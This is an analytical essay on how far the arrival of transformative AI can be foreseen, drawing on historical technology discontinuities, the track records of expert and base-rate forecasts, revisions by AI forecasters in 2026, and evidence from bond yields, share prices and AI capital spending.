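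The reactor came with more warning than this suggests. Enrico Fermi's team built about thirty smaller piles before the one that sustained a reaction in Chicago in December 1942. They measured a k of about 0.87 in 1941, and their estimates had passed 1 by the following summer. As workers stacked the graphite for the final pile, Fermi could calculate roughly which layer would be enough to sustain a reaction. People who knew what to measure therefore had over a year's notice, while outsiders had none because the work was secret and a pile with k below 1 produced nothing that could be sold.

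It isn't clear that AI has an equivalent of k. Astral Codex Ten points out that improvements to AI don't disappear the way neutrons do, and that a system that does part of the research still helps the people doing the rest. A threshold could still exist if ideas get harder to find. Each round of improvement would then make the next one slower below the threshold and faster above it.

Christiano doesn't accept the Wright Flyer as a counterexample either. In a later conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky distinguish innovations from industries. The Flyer had to get much better before it mattered to anyone, and by then many people were building aircraft and progress was steadier. Christiano thinks few people had worked on flight partly because the first machines were worth so little. He accepts that the atomic bomb was more sudden than almost anything else, but developing it took years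 and tens of billions of dollars in today's money.

In part, Yudkowsky is talking about when an invention first works, while Christiano is talking about when it has a wide economic effect. The first working airplane surprised nearly everybody, but few people were surprised by the airplane's economic effect, which came decades later. Christiano's argument is strong for the later date, but it is weaker for AI than for aircraft if the first working AI can do its own development, which the Wright Flyer could not.

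DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Christiano estimated that its successor AlphaZero was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was about 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and other complications, he estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously spent on Go.

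### Counting sudden jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measured jumps in the same way across many older technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, defines the size of a jump as

(new record − old record) / previous yearly progress − years since the old record

If a record had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke it.

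A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, which came from 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. About a third of the trends had at least one of these, and the average chance of one occurring in a given trend was about 0.1 per cent a year. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

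*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Someone tracking a different measure could have foreseen several of the jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Possible notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Telegraphs on land, failed attempts at a cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 | Little |
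| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Growing range of aircraft |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for its weight | About 7,000 | Discovery of fission |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Growing speed of rockets |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A related ceramic in 1986 |

The Atlantic flight is the clearest case. The Wright Flyer's top speed of about 30 miles an hour was close to that of a fast ocean liner. Aircraft got faster over the next 16 years, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919, two pilots made the crossing about four times as fast as the best ship. This would have astonished a forecaster who tracked Atlantic crossings, but much less so one who tracked aircraft range.

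Jumps were also much more common in particular features of products than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Even the atomic bomb did not clearly make explosions cheaper. This supports Christiano, because investors mostly pay for overall value, in which sudden jumps are rarer.

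AI Impacts' record of airspeeds starts in 1903, so it can't show whether the Wright Flyer itself was a jump. Over the next 73 years, the record has only one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, which is evidence about the aircraft industry once it existed. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and AlexNet's image-recognition scores, had no jumps of ten years or more, but the image-recognition data before AlexNet covered only two years.

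Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a fairer sample. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8 per cent of the list. The big jumps came on average 88 years after work on the technology began, or after 1750 if work began earlier, which is a rate of roughly 1 per cent a year.

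These are one person's judgements, based mostly on Wikipedia articles. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies in more depth and found jumps in three. The 24 per cent also covers a technology's whole history, while an AI forecaster usually cares about a particular decade. If a technology that has a big jump has a 1 per cent chance of it each year, a technology picked at random has only about a 2 per cent chance of a big jump in a given decade. For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30 per cent chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it has one, a 2 per cent chance each year, which comes to between 5 and 6 per cent over a decade. He admitted he had no principled way of making the adjustment.

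A commenter's more basic objection was that researchers with enough hindsight can find a smooth graph behind almost anything, but the Aztecs did not experience European progress in shipbuilding as gradual. How much warning people get depends on whether they can see the graph and understand it.

### What AI has sold so far

AI has clearly produced profitable opportunities before transforming the economy. Anthropic's sales were running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 and, by the company's account, $14 billion a year in February 2026. Much of the growth came from tools that write software. In 2021 Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations but is almost worthless because of the rest. The comparison fit later models poorly, because programmers can check a model's code before using it, unlike passengers, who can't check a car's turn in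 advance.

Christiano's prediction about world output is doing less well. The world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate, and even several times Anthropic's sales would be far below 1 per cent of it. If output first doubles in a single year in 2030, Christiano's prediction would normally require it to have doubled over the four years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029, and nearly a quarter of that time has passed. If transformative AI arrives as soon as some forecasters now expect, the warning will have come from the financial accounts of a few companies and hardly at all from national statistics.

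Revenue is an imperfect warning, because nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to a given ability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still use it as one way to forecast when AI will automate programming, but they prefer to use the speed-up that AI gives to engineers at AI companies. If engineers work u times as fast with AI as without it, the forecaster extrapolates the growth of the gain, u − 1. Suppose u is 1.5, the gain doubles every six months, and full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 5. The gain then has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. The speed-up is a more direct measure of programming ability than revenue is, but the forecaster still has to guess what speed-up corresponds to full automation.

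### Famous mistakes

The other possible warning is an expert's forecast. People often cite four remarks by scientists and inventors as proof that such forecasts are useless.

In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had estimated flight was fifty years away. He told the story as a joke about his failings as a prophet. In later legal testimony, he remembered predicting that people would fly, but not within his lifetime. A biography written with Orville's help has him saying "a thousand years". The versions agree that he was discouraged in 1901, after a disappointing season of gliding, but none of them shows that he had made a considered forecast.

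In September 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in *McClure's Magazine* that a useful flying machine would require some new metal or some new force. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, he asked in *The Independent* whether flight might be a problem that people could never solve. He thought inventors needed a new material or force, when they needed to learn how to control the machine.

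Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the experiments he was describing, which fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, was annoyed by the next day's report in *The Times* and soon thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. He applied for a patent in 1934, but nobody knew of an element that would work until the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938.

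Szilard later recalled that in early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Fermi had a reactor running less than four years later. Fermi's remark is the only one of the four with a probability attached, and one success doesn't show that ten per cent was wrong, because events with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

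People remember these remarks because the inventions came soon afterwards. Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake, predicting advances too early. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of their predictions to the original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994.

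Some accounts of early optimism about AI are exaggerated too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so the most common answer was the one that held up.

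### Forecasts that somebody scored

A fairer test is to score a whole list of forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of experts score the list in 2002, and they judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, perhaps because those fields had a long, steady trend in the cost of an input.

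Ray Kurzweil also forecast mostly from that trend, with much worse results. Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to judge 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. They rated about a quarter true or mostly true and more than half plainly false. Many of the predictions were about how people would use computers, and knowing that chips will get cheaper is little help in predicting that.

Hit rates like these don't measure skill on their own, because anyone can get a high one by predicting easy things. A 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues is more informative because it compared methods across several hundred technology forecasts. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Forecasters were about as likely to predict a technology too late as too early, so there's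 no simple correction for a forecast date.

*Timing Technology*, an essay by gwern, is about the gap between predicting whether a technology will succeed and predicting when. It starts from a 1988 book about MIT's Media Lab, whose researchers foresaw much of what people later did with broadband and smartphones. Few of them got rich from these predictions, because their timing was off by a few years. Online pet food was a famous failure in 2000 and a business worth billions two decades later. Eric Jackson, a technology investor, expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until they suddenly did.

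gwern's explanation is that a product needs many things to be ready at once, and a forecaster can see that all of them will come without knowing which will be last. People then keep trying. Whoever happens to try at the right moment succeeds and looks like a visionary, while everyone forgets the earlier failures. Virtual reality shows that the mistake can go either way. Enthusiasts foresaw it in the 1950s, decades before computers and screens were good enough. But Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that somebody could have built his headset for about $500 in 2008, and nobody was paying attention.

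A weakness of the argument is that a prediction with no date can never fail. If a technology from the Media Lab book still doesn't exist, gwern can say that it hasn't arrived yet. His examples are mostly ideas that eventually worked, so they can't show how often visionaries are wrong about what will work. But they are good evidence that being right about what will work doesn't help much in predicting when.

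### Starting from a base rate

If experts are poor at predicting dates, a forecaster could ignore their arguments and ask how often projects like building human-level AI succeed. Tom Davidson did this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who knows only that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and haven't succeeded.

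Davidson treated each year as an attempt. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the following m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

The forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is, so each failure is evidence that it is harder than it looked. With Davidson's central choice of 300 for N, the yearly chance was 1 in 300 in 1957, 1 in 301 in 1958 and, after 70 failures, 1 in 370 in 2027. Seventy years of failure reduce the chance by less than a fifth, because a forecaster who starts with such a small yearly chance already expects many failures.

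The formula's result depends on N, which the forecaster has to estimate by comparing AI with something else. The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2027.

| What AI is compared with | Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an old rule for complete ignorance) | 1 in 2 | 1.4% | 12% |
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields | 1 in 50 | 0.8% | 8% |
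| Famous conjectures in mathematics | 1 in 170 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Davidson's central choice | 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Davidson's low choice | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The choice of comparison changes the answer by a factor of 13. Astral Codex Ten calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis", in which one side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, the other compares it to the atomic bomb, and neither can win.

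The result depends just as much on what counts as an attempt. A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in 1960. Suppose an attempt is a fixed amount of research, set so that all the research since 1956 still counts as 70 attempts. If researchers do as much again in the next ten years, that adds another 70 attempts, and Davidson's central choice gives 16 per cent instead of 2.6 per cent. Davidson combined several ways of counting and estimated an 8 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

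He didn't offer this as his full forecast. The method counts 2026 as a failure just like 1974, even though AI systems now do work that takes people days. It is a useful check on anyone who is nearly certain that AI will, or won't, arrive soon, because it shows how much other evidence they need, and there was a great deal of other evidence in 2026.

### How forecasters moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is a good example because its members publish their dates every few months. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, their most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

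They spent 2025 moving those dates back. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could take over programming was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75.

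AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier again, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Both changed their forecasts because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed and AI programming tools had impressed them in practice. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original forecast and expected slower progress, moved its estimate only from 2032 to 2031.

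The biggest change came in November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their forecasts because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which on a logarithmic scale is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The group's 2025 scenario had not reached that speed-up until five months later.

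Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its fast progress in mathematics.

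Ege Erdil of Mechanize expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month. Erdil's date is later partly because automating every job takes longer than automating AI research. Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

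The agreement among the others is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's work and the AI Futures Project's November change rests mainly on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't check. Patel's reason is more independent because it concerns mathematics, a separate area of ability. But computers can check mathematical answers, so progress there may be faster than in research that takes months to judge.

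People who expected fast AI progress have still been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results can help correct short-range forecasts, but they cover a single period in which AI sped up, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have done well.

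### A record that would settle it

Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known. One of the few is a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. That is a modest shift, and mathematics contests are only loosely connected to their argument about the world economy.

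A proper record would contain many such questions, chosen in advance by someone other than the forecasters. Each forecast would need a probability, a date and a rule for deciding the result. Twenty unrelated questions would be barely enough to distinguish a forecaster whose "70 per cent" events happen 70 per cent of the time from one whose events happen half the time. But AI questions are usually related, because one year of fast progress makes every cautious forecast wrong at once. The record therefore has to cover slow years as well as fast ones. It should also include a simple baseline forecast that extends the current trend.

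Researchers can test AI forecasts before transformative AI arrives by looking at how forecasters revise them. A forecaster who already uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If they give a 30 per cent chance of some event by 2030 and expect to say 50 per cent next year, they should say 50 per cent now. If revisions across many questions keep going in the same direction, forecasters are reacting too slowly, and readers should move their own dates further that way than the forecasters have. In the large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, a pattern that could come from well-informed forecasts or from forecasts that overreact to the latest news.

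The record should also measure how much warning each forecaster gave. For every milestone that AI reached, it would show how many months beforehand the forecaster first put the odds above 50%. It would also show how often they gave such odds to milestones that AI then missed. A forecaster who gives two years' notice, with one false alarm in every four warnings, is useful to a government that needs two years to prepare. One whose median moves by more than a year between August and November has not yet shown that they can give that much notice.

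## Whether financial prices can date a technology

Forecasters changed their dates for transformative AI several times in 2026. Market prices might be a better guide, but only if they move before the technology arrives. In past booms, share prices mostly rose while a technology was spreading, years or decades after its invention.

### Railways, electricity and the internet

Nobody in the United States could bet on railways before they existed, because there were no railway shares to buy. John Stevens ran the country's first locomotive in 1825, on a circular track in New Jersey. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) has railway share prices only from 1831, when steam trains were already carrying passengers.

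The internet's predecessor, Arpanet, began in 1969 with money from the Department of Defense, so no investor had to foresee it. Researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, released the World Wide Web around 1990. In August 1995, Netscape, a browser company, became the first internet company to sell shares to the public, and the technology-heavy NASDAQ index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000. The stock boom therefore came several years after the web's invention, at about the time people began using it. The number of web servers grew from 23,000 in mid-1995 to about 30 million in mid-2001.

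Electricity may have contributed to two stock market booms. Electric power first appeared around 1880. American share prices peaked relative to earnings in 1901, which *The Economist*, quoted by Pástor and Veronesi, attributed to the inventions of the late nineteenth century. Shares had lost 70 per cent of their real value by 1920, then soared again as factories finally made good use of electricity. Anyone who took the 1901 peak as a sign that electricity was about to transform the economy would have been about twenty years early.

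Investors in the 1920s seem to have recognised good inventions. Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, studied how the stock market valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and responded to the quality of the inventions. The crash of 1929 did not greatly reduce the value of this patented knowledge relative to physical assets. But a patent describes something already invented, so this evidence doesn't show that investors could predict inventions.

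*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018), the broadest study, has the same limit. It examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles, meaning rapid rises followed by falls, in the share prices of the companies behind 73 per cent of them. The bubbles were larger for more radical and more visible innovations, and for those that helped other products sell, as smartphones did for apps. Investors who held the shares from the start of a bubble to its end still beat the market.

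Sorescu and colleagues looked for bubbles only after each product went on sale, and only among innovations that became important. If half of failed technologies also had bubbles, seeing a bubble would multiply the odds of success by only about 1.5.

Investors may still be able to see ahead, but shares in a new industry are a poor place to look for early warnings because the industry has to exist first. Shares in canal companies might be a better place to look for signs of the railway.

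### Why shares rise and then fall

Pástor and Veronesi explain these booms without assuming that investors are irrational. In their model, a new technology has just appeared and nobody knows whether it would make the economy more productive or less. A few small companies try it, and everyone learns from their results. The rest of the economy switches only if the expected gain in yearly productivity is greater than

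−log(1 − κ) / A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the share of the economy's capital that switching would use up, γ measures how much people dislike risk, and σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. A is a little less than the number of years left to use the technology. If κ is 10 per cent, γ is 4 and A is 10, the gain has to exceed 3.5 percentage points a year when σ is 4 points. That threshold falls to 1.7 points once people have learned enough to halve σ.

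As a switch becomes more likely, good results raise the profits investors expect from the small companies, which raises their share prices. But the shares also become riskier, and investors can't avoid this risk by owning other things. Suppose a share will pay $100 if the technology works well and $50 if it works badly, with even odds. While only a few companies use the technology, the outcome hardly affects anyone's total wealth, so the share is worth about $75, ignoring interest. Once the whole economy depends on it, people will be 20 per cent richer in the good case and 20 per cent poorer in the bad one. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is then worth about five times as much to them in the bad case, which is when the share pays least. The share's price therefore falls to about $58, although its expected payment hasn't changed.

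In the model, the good news about profits outweighs the extra risk at first but not later, so shares in companies using the technology rise and then fall even when it succeeds. Other companies' shares fall too, but by less. Investors can't predict the fall because they don't know at the time whether the economy will adopt the technology.

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with two American booms. A share's beta is the percentage by which its price tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1 per cent.

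| | Railways, 1830–1861 | Internet, 1992–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the new industry's shares | 58%, June 1853 to October 1857 | About 75%, March 2000 to October 2002 |
| Fall in other shares | 34% | Much smaller |
| Beta of the new industry | 0.2 in 1850, 1.8 in 1856 | 1.0 in 1997, 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Year of large-scale adoption, according to the model | About 1857 | 2002 |

The prices fit the model well, but Pástor and Veronesi partly inferred the adoption dates from those same prices. Some independent evidence supports the dates. The first railway bridge across the Mississippi opened in 1856, and American productivity growth rose from 1 per cent a year in 2002 to 2.5 per cent in 2004. However, a banking panic also hit share prices in 1857, and before 1848 there were never more than five railway shares with usable monthly returns.

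Railway shares lost more than half their value in a decade when the American network grew from about 9,000 miles to more than 30,000. A forecaster who took the fall as a sign that railways were failing would have been badly wrong.

The model takes the invention as given, so it can't show whether share prices reflect an invention before it appears. It implies that established companies' shares drop when a new technology unexpectedly appears, because switching will be costly and risky. Other economists predict a similar drop because established companies can't or won't use the technology. The first sign of a transformative technology in share prices could therefore be a fall, which would be easy to mistake for a reaction to other bad news.

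### Bond yields around AI releases

Government bonds exist before a particular technology does, so they avoid the problem of the missing railway shares. Andrews and Farboodi examined American bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They reasoned that investors learn something from a release about how fast AI is improving.

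Bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began ten to fifteen trading days before a release. News may have leaked, since outsiders sometimes test a model early. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Yields change for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random dates, keeping the same number in each year, and repeated this 5,000 times. In another, they kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it required dropping every release after early July 2025.

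They also divided the releases by whether the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the time of release. The table shows the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, after correcting for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
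| All 30 | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with earlier AI dates | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 with earlier AI dates | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with later AI dates | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| 13 with later AI dates | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

Researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent. The fall around all releases is fairly convincing over the shorter period, but the fall over six weeks could easily be chance. The evidence of a fall is stronger for releases that brought AI dates forward, with no clear change around the others.

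A third test used the size of each change in the Metaculus date. Over the shorter period, yields tended to fall more when the date moved further forward. For 20-year Treasuries, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Over the longer period, it was only 0.17.

The pattern doesn't depend on any single release. This matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could also have moved prices. Dropping two or three releases could make the result statistically insignificant but did not reverse it. At long maturities, the pattern also held when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic news and when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings or Treasury auctions.

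The effects of individual releases are also hard to separate, because 16 of the 30 came in 2025 and the periods around them overlap heavily. Each period includes 30 trading days on either side of a release, so an average day falls in about two periods. Andrews and Farboodi's regression can separate the effects only if every release affects yields in roughly the same way.

More surprisingly, neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 index moved clearly around the releases. If a release contains important news about AI, a chip company's shares should react to it. Nvidia's price may swing so much that a modest reaction is hard to detect, but the lack of a clear reaction is still a reason for caution.

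PIMCO, an investment company, found something similar by counting only the release days. It tracked the real interest rate that markets implied for a five-year period starting five years later. From January 2023 this rate rose by about one percentage point overall, but it fell by about one point over 43 AI release days, so it rose by about two points over all the other days. Even if AI news was lowering the rate, something else was raising it by more.

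### How good news about AI could lower yields

Chow and colleagues argue that faster expected growth should raise real interest rates, so the fall is the opposite of what they would predict. If their framework is taken literally, the average release made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that totals 1.47 points of growth or nearly 3 points of probability. It's hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress convinced investors that most of the economy's ordinary growth would disappear.

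Andrews and Farboodi could rule out one simple explanation, that only the chance of an extreme outcome had changed. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of the paper, showed that extinction and unlimited abundance affect prices in the same way, because an extra dollar is worthless in both. If p is the chance of either, then

price of any bond = (1 − p) × its value if money still matters

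The prices of an ordinary Treasury and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day both contain the factor (1 − p), so it cancels when one price is divided by the other. A change in p alone would not change the ratio. For long maturities, the ratio rose around AI releases, so something besides p must have changed, perhaps expected inflation.

There are at least three explanations in which investors see faster AI progress as good news for growth and yields still fall.

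In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, which Marginal Revolution summarises, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 per cent. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may lose wages and miss the gains.

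As a rough example, suppose the owners of AI companies account for 40 per cent of consumption, and their consumption grows by 29 per cent a year while everyone else's falls by 1 per cent. Total consumption then grows by 11 per cent. If bond prices depend on the second group, and impatience is 1 per cent and γ is 1, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 1 − 1, or zero. If everyone's consumption had grown by 11 per cent, the rate would have been 12 per cent.

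The weak point in this argument is that the owners should want to borrow at zero interest and spend some of their future wealth now, which would push the rate back up unless something limited their borrowing. Maresca had also reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (2025), households value wealth for the advantage it will give them after AI arrives, and the expectation of AI pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Whether that expectation raises or lowers rates depends on which assumptions are closer to the truth.

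Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. This loosely supports the idea that distribution matters, since investors may expect the gains from freely available models to spread more widely. But the two kinds of release also differ in other ways.

**Richer people save more.** Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble*", builds a model in which AI takes over workers' tasks and moves income to the owners of capital, who save more as they get wealthier. In the long run the interest rate is

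R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is how strongly they want to hold wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4 per cent and θW rises from 1 to 3, the rate falls from 2 per cent to 1.

In Caballero's model, the interest rate rises while companies are building data centres and falls only after they have installed enough of them. A long-term yield is roughly an average of the short-term rates that investors expect. If AI raised rates by one point for 5 years and lowered them by one point for the following 25, the 30-year yield would fall by about two-thirds of a point, but the 5-year yield would rise. Around AI releases, yields instead fell at nearly every maturity, and among inflation-linked bonds they fell most at the short end. Higher saving may matter eventually, but it explains this evidence poorly.

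**Safer government debt.** The arguments so far treat Treasuries as safe. Lustig (2026) says bond investors have started treating them as risky, though central banks haven't. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that anyone who owns a 10-year Treasury is betting on AI, because growth helps the government pay its debts. Blockworks, a financial news company, reports that government spending rises by only about eight cents for every extra dollar of tax that growth brings in. Lustig estimates that if AI adds half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth, revenue will reach 20.1 per cent of GDP by 2055 and spending before interest will fall to 18.9 per cent.

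A Treasury yield then has two parts, the safe interest rate and the compensation for the government's debt problems. If good AI news raised the safe rate by 0.1 percentage points and lowered the compensation by 0.2, an observer would see the yield fall by 0.1, even though the safe rate had risen as Chow and colleagues said it would.

Andrews and Farboodi could partly check this explanation, and the evidence counts against it. The price of insurance against an American government default didn't change much around the releases. Yields also fell on inflation-linked bonds, which protect investors if the government lets inflation shrink its debts, a risk that may worry them more than outright default.

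Other economists still expect AI to raise interest rates. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, thinks a big rise in productivity growth would probably require higher rates. Good prospects also make companies want to invest more and compete for savings. AI companies are borrowing heavily, so this effect must exist. Either other forces outweighed it around the releases, or investors had already allowed for it.

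### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies also reveal their expectations by what they build. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or 2.4 per cent of American GDP, well above the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. The estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion.

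Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to break even. In their model, a company whose capital becomes m times as productive wants m times as much of it. If I is total spending over the four years from 2024, K is the capital the companies started with and d is the share that wears out each year, then

m = (I / K + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d)

The denominator covers building the new capital once and replacing what wears out for three more years. AI equipment lasts about four years, so d is 0.25. K is $620 billion, the amount of capital that spending of $155 billion a year would maintain. With total spending of $2,452 billion, m is 2.7.

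That number depends partly on the 2027 spending figure, which no company has confirmed. If spending stays at $755 billion that year, m falls to 2.4. The estimate also assumes that the companies are right on average. They could all be too optimistic, as telecommunications companies were in the 1990s, or each could be building for customers that only one of them will win.

To forecast the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. In their forecast, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030, depending on how many jumps occur, though the paper's introduction gives about 40 for the top case. They take the size of a jump from spending data, but the dates come from public forecasts, including those on Metaculus, and from the choice of 50 per cent to represent the greatest uncertainty. The method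 therefore can't provide independent evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

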